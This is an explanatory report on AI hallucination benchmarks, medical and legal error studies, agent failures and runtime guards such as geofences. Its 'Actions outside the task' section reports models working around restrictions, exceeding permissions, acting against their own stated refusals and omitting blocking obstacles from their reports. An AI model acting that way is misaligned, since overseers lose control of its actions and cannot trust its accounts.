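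Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On average, guessing those 40 instead of declining them raises its score from 60 to 72 but adds 28 wrong answers. In a post published with the paper, OpenAI gave a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

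The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

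points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.75. The model in the example would score 60 by declining the hard questions and 72 − 3 × 28 = −12 by guessing.

With a 75% confidence threshold, the least certain answers are still wrong almost one time in four, although more confident answers bring the average down. Keeping even the least certain answers to one error in 1,000 would require a threshold of 99.9% and a penalty of 999 points. The model's confidence would also have to be accurate at that level, which is hard to check because errors would be so rare.

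Kalai and colleagues want developers to build these thresholds into the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing. Their argument is based on incentives, and they do not train a model under the new grading to see whether it hallucinates less.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several mathematical results seem to show that every language model must hallucinate, but they depend on assumptions that a developer may be able to avoid.

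Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models that produce text without a question to answer. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theorem counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper extends the lower limit to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", but still only when δ is small.

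*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different argument. It lists all the models of a certain kind and defines the right answers so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second differs from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one question. The proof counts any response other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It also doesn't show how often a model will be asked such a question in practice.

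Kalai and colleagues report that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones.

Kalai and colleagues use a counterexample to reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that this program's δ would be large, but a finished product doesn't have to match its training text closely enough to keep δ small, and post-training often moves a model away from that text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

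The counterexample has limited practical value, because such a program would be useless for most of what people ask language models. A developer can bring hallucination close to zero by making the model decline more questions, so the important measure is how many useful answers remain. That depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. If the prediction were perfect, the model would decline only the questions it would have got wrong. When confidence is a poor guide, avoiding a few false answers means losing many correct ones. Declining when unsure also doesn't prevent errors that the training text repeats so often that the model is confident of them.

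### Retrieval and the legal research tools

Developers can also give the model the facts it lacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, usually called retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model bases its answer on those passages. This helps most with rare facts, because a birthday that appeared once or never in the training text may be easy to look up.

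Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but point out two limits. If the search finds nothing useful, grading that rewards guessing still encourages the model to guess. Retrieval also doesn't prevent mistakes in handling information already in the input, such as miscounting letters.

Legal research was an early test of how far retrieval can reduce hallucination. Some companies sold AI tools to lawyers with the promise that connecting a model to a legal database eliminated or avoided hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), after registering their plan in advance. They wrote 202 legal questions, including ordinary research questions, questions that depended on a particular place or time, requests for simple facts and questions with a false premise. They put the questions to three commercial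 tools and to GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The legal research tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 but still did so often. Some answers were wrong even though the documents were real, including one that presented a legal standard on abortion that the US Supreme Court had already overruled. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the lowest hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%.

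These figures are for 2024 products and are a poor guide to what lawyers can buy now. Invented citations still reach the courts, however. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US cases involving them by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The increase may come from more lawyers using AI or more people checking, so it doesn't show that the tools got worse.

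Newer legal tests use more realistic tasks. One of them, listed among Artificial Analysis' evaluations on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### What the 2026 figures measure

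Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, also runs one of the main hallucination benchmarks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions that test both what models know and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, and models must answer without tools such as web search. The subjects include law, health, business and software engineering.

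Voss reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on this benchmark. Most readers would take this to mean that about one answer in 24 is false. Artificial Analysis defines the rate differently:

hallucination rate = (wrong answers) ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The correct answers are not in the denominator. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. To get the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, one has to multiply:

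wrong answers per question asked = (hallucination rate) × (1 − accuracy)

The 4.2% rate seems to be for Carbon's medium effort setting, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists that setting at 4%, the lowest of any model. Voss says Carbon had the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. At high effort, it answers 58% correctly. If its accuracy at medium effort is between 45% and 58%, it answers about 2% of all questions incorrectly and leaves between 40% and 53% unanswered or only partly answered.

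*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported at Carbon's launch that its hallucination rate is 11% at high effort. Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, 4%. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but this is true only of its medium setting.

The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score and one of the other figures are enough to estimate how each model divided its answers.

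| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score (67) on the benchmark, but also the highest hallucination rate in this table. It gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5, but its rate is higher because it fails on so few questions that wrong answers make up more than half of its failures.

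By this definition, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 50%. A very small model can have a low rate because it hardly answers anything. MiniCPM5-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

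The rate is still useful for finding out what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A developer who plans to add missing knowledge through retrieval may care more about this behavior than about what the model remembers.

Which of these models is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which matches a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Heavier penalties on the same results change the models' ranking.

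| Points lost per wrong answer | Matching threshold | Argon | Carbon, high | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 46 | 54 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 29 | 16 | −29 |

The models score almost the same with a penalty of 3 points, but the cautious Argon scores far higher with a penalty of 9. Fable might do better if its instructions stated the heavier penalty, since it could then decline more of the questions it was unsure about.

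Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. The best net scores were only slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, and they have since risen to 67. On the earlier version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, so it almost always gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. The old and new rates aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has removed questions that had become too easy and corrected others. But removing easy questions lowers most models' net scores, so the rise in scores probably understates the progress.

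### What "removed" could mean

No model in these results has a hallucination rate of zero. Even if a model answered all 3,000 questions without a false statement, we could be 95% confident only that its true rate on such questions was below about one in 1,000, which is weak assurance on Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale.

The result would also apply only to one version of the model at one setting. Carbon's rate at high effort is nearly three times both its own rate at medium effort and the rate of Argon, the earlier model. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A hospital that chose a model for its low rate would have to check the rate again after each update.

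Rates also vary with the task. Voss cites tests by the company Vectara in which models summarised documents they had been given. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older Google model than Carbon, had a rate of 3.3%, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had 7%. These figures can't be compared with Carbon's 4.2%, which comes from a test where the model had to recall facts without a document to draw on.

A developer can make the strongest claim about a single, narrow use. For example, a hospital could limit its assistant to looking up standard doses and have the software copy each dose from an approved list, so that the model never writes the number. If a drug wasn't on the list, the assistant would decline to answer. It would never invent a dose, but it could still look up the wrong drug, or give the standard dose for a patient whose kidneys can't tolerate it.

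## What still goes wrong when a language model invents nothing

An assistant that copies every dose from an approved list can't invent one, but it can still leave out a warning, give different advice about two similar patients, misread an image or repeat a mistake from a patient's record. If it can also place orders, it can do something nobody asked for. Researchers have measured all these kinds of error, most thoroughly in medicine, where doctors have graded models' omissions as well as their mistakes.

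### Omissions in medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four medical tools that use retrieval. They started from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and altered details to protect the patients. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each of the 4,249 actions for benefit and harm, and software compared the models' advice with these ratings. The researchers counted recommending an inappropriate action as an error of commission and leaving out an appropriate one as an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

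The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so removing every error of commission would reduce severe errors by less than 20%, a risk reduction worth of less than 1.25. Removing hallucination would probably achieve even less, because a model can recommend the wrong drug through poor judgement without stating anything false. The calculation assumes that hallucinations did not cause the omissions, but a model that invents a normal test result might leave out a necessary treatment because of it.

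Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. It never hallucinates, but following its advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any of the models. A developer who reduces hallucination by making a model decline more questions makes it behave more like this adviser. A doctor who sees that the model has declined can at least ask someone else, but may not notice when an answer is incomplete.

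The 80% figure may be too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading software often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told.

A second medical test had similar results. *IatroBench* (2026), which followed a plan registered in advance, scored harm from omission and harm from commission separately for six models. The average score was higher for omission in all six. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, but its omission result fell just short of statistical significance in the registered analysis, which excluded empty answers. Claude Opus, one of the models tested, assigned the main scores.

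### Summaries of medical records

Doctors also use language models to write notes and summarise records. A reviewer can check these against their source, which makes hallucination and omission easier to compare. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, marking statements that the transcript didn't support as hallucinations and relevant information missing from the note as omissions. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

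| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The published hallucination rate, 1.47%, is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which were almost four times as numerous, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Counted per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. Each hallucination was more likely to be major, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by only 3.4 to 1. Eliminating every hallucination would have removed 23% of the major errors.

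These totals combine 18 very different versions of the system. In one series of experiments, better instructions reduced the major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none, while two major hallucinations remained. Fixing hallucination in that version would have removed all the remaining major errors. Having the model first extract a list of facts and then write the note from it raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The share of harm due to omission therefore depends heavily on how developers build the system, and a team that has already dealt with omissions may have good reason to tackle hallucination next.

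Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a newer study, a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic IP Insights. This tool, in routine use in a system of seven hospitals, writes summaries from electronic records. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 pieces of information, and an automatic detector flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. They had checked the detector against doctors' judgements on only five summaries, where the two disagreed about 3% of the time. If the disagreement rate was the same for the other summaries, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%.

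The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but medical records contain a lot of repetition, so we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the tool left out anything important. When the tool generated a summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Hallucinations may explain some of the differences, but two summaries with no false statements can also differ in which facts they include, such as when one mentions a patient's kidney disease and the other leaves it out.

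In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. Most of the feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. One hallucination was potentially serious because the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate".

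Human notes have gaps too. Earlier research that Asgari and colleagues cite found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who didn't know who had written each one-line summary rated the model's as more accurate and more complete than the doctors'. A ten-week pilot at Stanford, which Hughes reported on for TechTarget, found low potential for harm in AI summaries of hospital stays. A tool that omits things may therefore improve on current practice, but that doesn't establish that it is safe enough to use without a check.

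### Inconsistent answers and misread images

A model that gives the right advice once may not give it again. In the NOHARM study, specialists altered each case in ways that should not have changed the advice, such as adding an item to the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency with questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row.

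The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, a model with 97% accuracy would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. The actual figure of 86% was higher because the mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Asking a question again can expose a mistake that the model makes only some of the time, but not one that it makes every time.

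An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. Models often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

Longer reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A developer could therefore eliminate many of the text errors with more reasoning and still have most of the visual ones.

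Visual errors would make up a different share in everyday use, because 58% of the questions in this benchmark include an image and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. Individual human answers to the first question in each group were right 91% of the time, and nobody tested whether people could be right 16 times in a row. But models and people tend to struggle with different things. Among the candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, where the models did worst.

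### Polluted input

A model can also give a false answer because it faithfully uses input that is wrong. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, found that models tend to accept false claims in realistic medical notes. Eyal Klang, Mount Sinai's head of generative AI, told HIT Consultant (2026) that a claim's wording influences these models more than its accuracy does. If a doctor records the wrong allergy, an accurate summary of the record repeats the mistake, and comparing the summary with the record won't reveal it.

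The system around a model can create such input by itself. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, the independent researcher Wei Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that Wu runs, an agent with about 40 scheduled jobs that sends its results to the user by messaging app. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong but the automatic indicators showed no problem.

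In four of the cases, the assistant presented made-up content as genuine. In one, a malformed character in text from the web caused a request to a model to fail. A bug then stored the error messages where the next step expected findings from the user's notes. A model looking for themes in this material wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user in a routine digest. The most important repair was adding a single operator to the code to send error messages to a separate channel.

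Wei Wu argues that in all four cases the model behaved as expected from its training, and that the fault lay in the input the system gave it. This is convincing for the error messages but less so for the other incidents. In one, the call to the model failed and ordinary software inserted leftover headings instead, so no model wrote the misleading text. In another, a model received a genuine list of research papers and announced a software release that had never happened, citing an invented source. A more careful model might have avoided this, and might also have recognised the error messages as errors. Cleaning up the input, however, helps every model the assistant uses.

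The other 18 failures had different causes. In one, the agent finished a task and wrote a note in a file whose name had a special meaning for the software. Any text in that file caused the model to answer with a short acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and another part of the system deleted acknowledgements from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed. The longest failure lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking both a backup and the tools for investigating the problem, and the tools returned empty results that looked normal.

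Fixing these faults one at a time did little to prevent new ones. Wei Wu compared the first 15 incidents with the checks in place before each and found that those checks would have fully caught none of them. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly stopped 13 from happening again. New forms of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, as they would for Koopman's car, which faces 100,000 kinds of surprise. The incidents come from eight weeks of one person's assistant, so they can't show how common each cause is elsewhere, and the count leaves out failures that nobody has noticed.

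### Actions outside the task

An agent can do harm without making a false statement. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that tools turn a model's mistakes into changes in the outside world. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence, but a deleted record or submitted form has already had an effect.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A model can act this way without holding a false belief, since it can describe a restriction accurately and still work around it.

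A model's written answer can also differ from what it does. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In some runs, the model refused in words, then opened the database and tried to remove the record. A test that checked only the text would have recorded a refusal. The models are old and the study used only four tasks, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does today.

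Developers can reduce unwanted actions separately from hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they exceed their permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In a hospital, an agent that couldn't open a patient's allergy list might write a discharge letter without it. Every sentence in the letter could be true, but the doctor who signed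 it wouldn't know that the allergies hadn't been checked.

Agents can also lose information during long tasks. When a session contains more text than a model can process at once, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. OpenAI notes that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. An agent working from that summary might try the same fix again. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes throughout a session to avoid this.

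### How much "hallucination" covers

One could object that all of these errors are hallucinations in a wider sense, so a model free of hallucination would make none of them. Some researchers use the word that broadly. Yu and colleagues call it "operational hallucination" when an agent keeps repeating the same tool call. In one of their tests, an agent calculated an average profit over and over until it ran out of turns, getting the right answer each time.

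There is a reasonable case for including omissions too. The heading "Allergies" implies that the list is complete, so leaving out an allergy makes that claim false. A miscount of mugs fits even a fairly ordinary definition, because the model fluently states a false number. Patients and other users also care more about whether they can rely on an answer than about how its mistakes are classified.

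The trouble is that a wider definition takes in errors that need different remedies.

| Error | An invented fact? | A false statement? | A remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up dose | Yes | Yes | Look the dose up, or decline to answer |
| "Platform crisis" based on error messages | Yes | Yes | Keep error messages out of the input |
| Miscounted mugs | No | Yes | Better visual perception |
| Wrong allergy copied from a record | No | Yes | Correct the record |
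| Missing allergy | No | Only by implication | Ask for it explicitly |
| Correct calculation repeated endlessly | No | No | Limit the number of repeats |
| Working around a restriction | No | No | Better training, or tighter permissions |

In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, the share of errors that count as hallucinations depends on the definition. Outright fabrications made up 4% of all errors. The researchers' own definition also covers other unsupported statements, such as denying a symptom that the patient had reported, which raises the share to 10%. If omissions count too, the share is 100%, but then "removing hallucination" means removing every error, which no single change to the system does.

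A broad term would still be useful if all these errors had one cause, but their causes are at least partly separate. Extra reasoning helps with text far more than with images, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models improved on actions while getting worse at reporting obstacles. Some improvements do reduce several kinds of error at once. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a system of several cooperating models for stroke care had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model, and an omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 38.5%. The retrieval tools in the NOHARM study also had the lowest rates of severe error, and most of those errors were omissions. But because not every improvement reduces every kind of error, a developer who reports having fixed hallucination needs to state which errors became rarer and measure the others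 again.

Published rates are also hard to compare because studies define hallucination differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Models and tasks vary too, so definitions explain only part of this range. The checklist discusses a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Companies that sell AI products also publish counts, such as ChatSee's figure of under 10% for hallucination. A low share like this is weak evidence that other errors matter more, because a vendor chooses the categories, draws on its own customers and may benefit from making a particular problem look large or small. The count is also a poor measure of harm unless the vendor records how serious each failure was. Omissions are especially likely to be missing, because a user who never received a warning may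 not know there was anything to report.

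## Guards that check or override a component's actions

Developers can remove a source of error only once they know about it. A guard can also stop errors that nobody anticipated, but only if it can recognise danger without relying on the component and has a safe action to take. For example, a guard that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace usually meets both conditions.

### An AI pilot inside a geofence

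A geofence is a boundary in the air that software enforces. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, illustrates the need for one with an unmanned aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and ended up at Bergen Peak in Colorado. Bloomfield and Rushby use a geofenced aircraft to show that conventional technology can sometimes guard an AI completely. They assume that the aircraft is safe anywhere inside the fence, however badly the AI flies it.

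*SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes NASA's Safeguard, a guard that works independently of an aircraft's autopilot. It takes the aircraft's position from an ordinary navigation system and compares it with limits that the operator loaded before the flight. Its rules cover regions to stay in, regions to stay out of, speed and altitude.

The guard has to act before the aircraft reaches the fence. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground, and the guard can only cut the motors. Ignoring wind and air resistance, the drone falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels 90 metres forward. It covers another 10 metres if the guard takes half a second to react, and its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The guard must therefore trigger at least 105 metres from the fence.

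According to Tech Briefs, Safeguard estimates during the flight the path the aircraft would follow after a shutdown. Engineers can also work out the limit beforehand. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) defines a "critical volume", the largest region in which cutting the power still keeps the vehicle inside the fence.

A wider margin is safer but leaves the AI less room. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simple rule that takes control from the AI whenever the aircraft comes within a fixed distance of the edge. In a square block of airspace one kilometre wide, a 105-metre margin on every side would leave the AI only 62% of the area.

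The safe state depends on the aircraft and on what lies below it. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) describes a German cargo drone whose guard ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence, to keep it from reaching a populated area. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a neural network flies the test aircraft with a human safety pilot on board, and a separate monitor gives the pilot control if the aircraft leaves its permitted range of flight conditions. Where neither option is suitable, a conventional guidance system can steer the aircraft back.

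### Simplex, doer/checker and ASTM F3269

Engineers have several names for this arrangement. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In Simplex, a high-performance controller normally does the work, and a simpler controller that engineers have checked much more thoroughly takes over when necessary. The computer scientist Lui Sha summarized the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". In a doer/checker design, a "doer" proposes actions and a "checker" can veto them. Some versions add a fallback, because an aircraft still has to be flown after a veto.

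The standards organisation ASTM turned the approach into guidance for aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes these main parts:

- The complex function is a part that has not gone through the usual aviation checks, such as an AI pilot.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
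- The recovery function is a thoroughly checked controller that can keep the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the limit of safe behaviour, and the recovery function takes over when the aircraft crosses the inner one. If the recovery function brings the aircraft back inside the inner boundary, the monitor may return control to the AI. Otherwise the recovery function can stay in charge while the aircraft is between the two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the guard has failed. Designers also have to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth between the AI and the recovery function.

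A guard is useful only where it can both detect a problem and deal with it. In a strong wind, for instance, a monitor might measure the drone's position accurately, but a drone with its motors off could blow across the fence. F3269 requires designers to identify the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function are effective, and to operate the aircraft only in those conditions.

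A guard can monitor a person instead of a machine. F3269 gives the example of a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The "complex function" it monitors is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

The guard needs the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without a guard. Developers can then update the AI more quickly and cheaply, because less of the aircraft's safety depends on it. The standard still warns against using a guard as a substitute for designing the AI well.

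### The arithmetic of coverage

A guard's coverage is the share of dangerous errors that it catches in time. The risk that remains is approximately

dangerous failures = (component's dangerous error rate) × (1 − coverage) + (harm the guard causes)

Suppose a component makes one dangerous error in 1,000 demands and the guard catches 99% of these errors. If the guard does no harm, one demand in 100,000 ends in a dangerous failure. To reach the airliner standard of one in a billion, the guard would have to catch a much larger share of the errors.

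| Component's dangerous errors | Coverage needed for one failure in a billion |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

If the component makes a tenth as many errors, the guard can miss ten times as large a share of them without letting more errors through. Improving the component and guarding it can therefore support each other, provided that the improvement doesn't change which errors the guard misses.

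Even a guard that catches every error can cause more accidents than the target allows. If it intervenes by mistake once in 1,000 demands, and one mistaken intervention in 10,000 causes an accident, it adds one accident in 10 million demands, a hundred times the target of one in a billion.

Testing can't easily establish coverage of 99.9999%. To be 95% confident that a guard misses fewer than one dangerous error in a million, engineers would have to see it catch about three million in a row. If the component made one such error per 1,000 demands, that would take about three billion demands. Engineers could provoke errors deliberately, but only the kinds they had thought of.

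A geofence guard follows a rule that is simple enough to analyse. NASA's developers proved mathematically that the algorithms in Safeguard, one such guard, meet their specification. The proof doesn't cover a faulty position signal, which engineers have to deal with separately.

Coverage also depends on which errors the component makes, so it can change even when the guard stays the same. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a million demands, and the guard catches 990 and misses 10. Retraining the AI then removes 900 of the errors that the guard was catching. Of the 100 that remain, the guard catches 90 and still misses 10. Its coverage has dropped from 99% to 90%, and the system is no safer.

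The failure rate would still be one in 100,000 demands, but an engineer who assumed that coverage was still 99% would expect one in a million. The coverage of the hospital's dose check likewise falls from 48% to 20% once the model stops inventing doses. If the developers had instead removed the 10 errors that the guard misses, they would have eliminated the failures, although the AI's own error rate would have fallen by only 1%.

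### A guard that cannot see the pedestrian

The geofence guard works because a navigation system can locate an aircraft without AI, but a self-driving car needs machine learning to recognise what is around it. Its perception system builds a model of nearby objects and their positions, which another part of the AI uses to choose what to do.

Engineers can write a conventional guard that applies the laws of motion and the rules of the road to each proposed action. If the AI plans to move into a gap that is too small, the guard can reject the plan. But if the guard uses the AI's own model of the surroundings and a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard will approve driving straight at her, even if its rules are perfect.

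Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to arrange the parts. Four of them show the main choices.

| Architecture | If the AI misses a pedestrian | Overall assurance |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a guard | Nothing else can stop the car | None |
| AI with an independent, simple guard | The guard may detect an obstacle and brake | Strong, for the hazards the guard covers |
| AI with a guard that shares its model | The guard also misses her | None, because the shared model may be wrong |
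| AI with both guards | Only the independent guard can help | Same as the independent guard, with fewer emergency interventions |

Automatic emergency braking resembles the independent, simple guard, though some versions use machine learning. A basic version combines a sensor such as radar with rules about how the car moves, and it needs only to detect that something is in the way. But it covers only a narrow range of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections.

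Designers can also give the guard its own AI perception, which helps only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the component, or they can change the task. A shuttle bus on its own closed track, for example, doesn't have to tell pedestrians from cyclists, so a conventional guard may be enough.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. Federal investigators at the NTSB reconstructed from the car's records how the system had classified her and where it had predicted she would go. Most of the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

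| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
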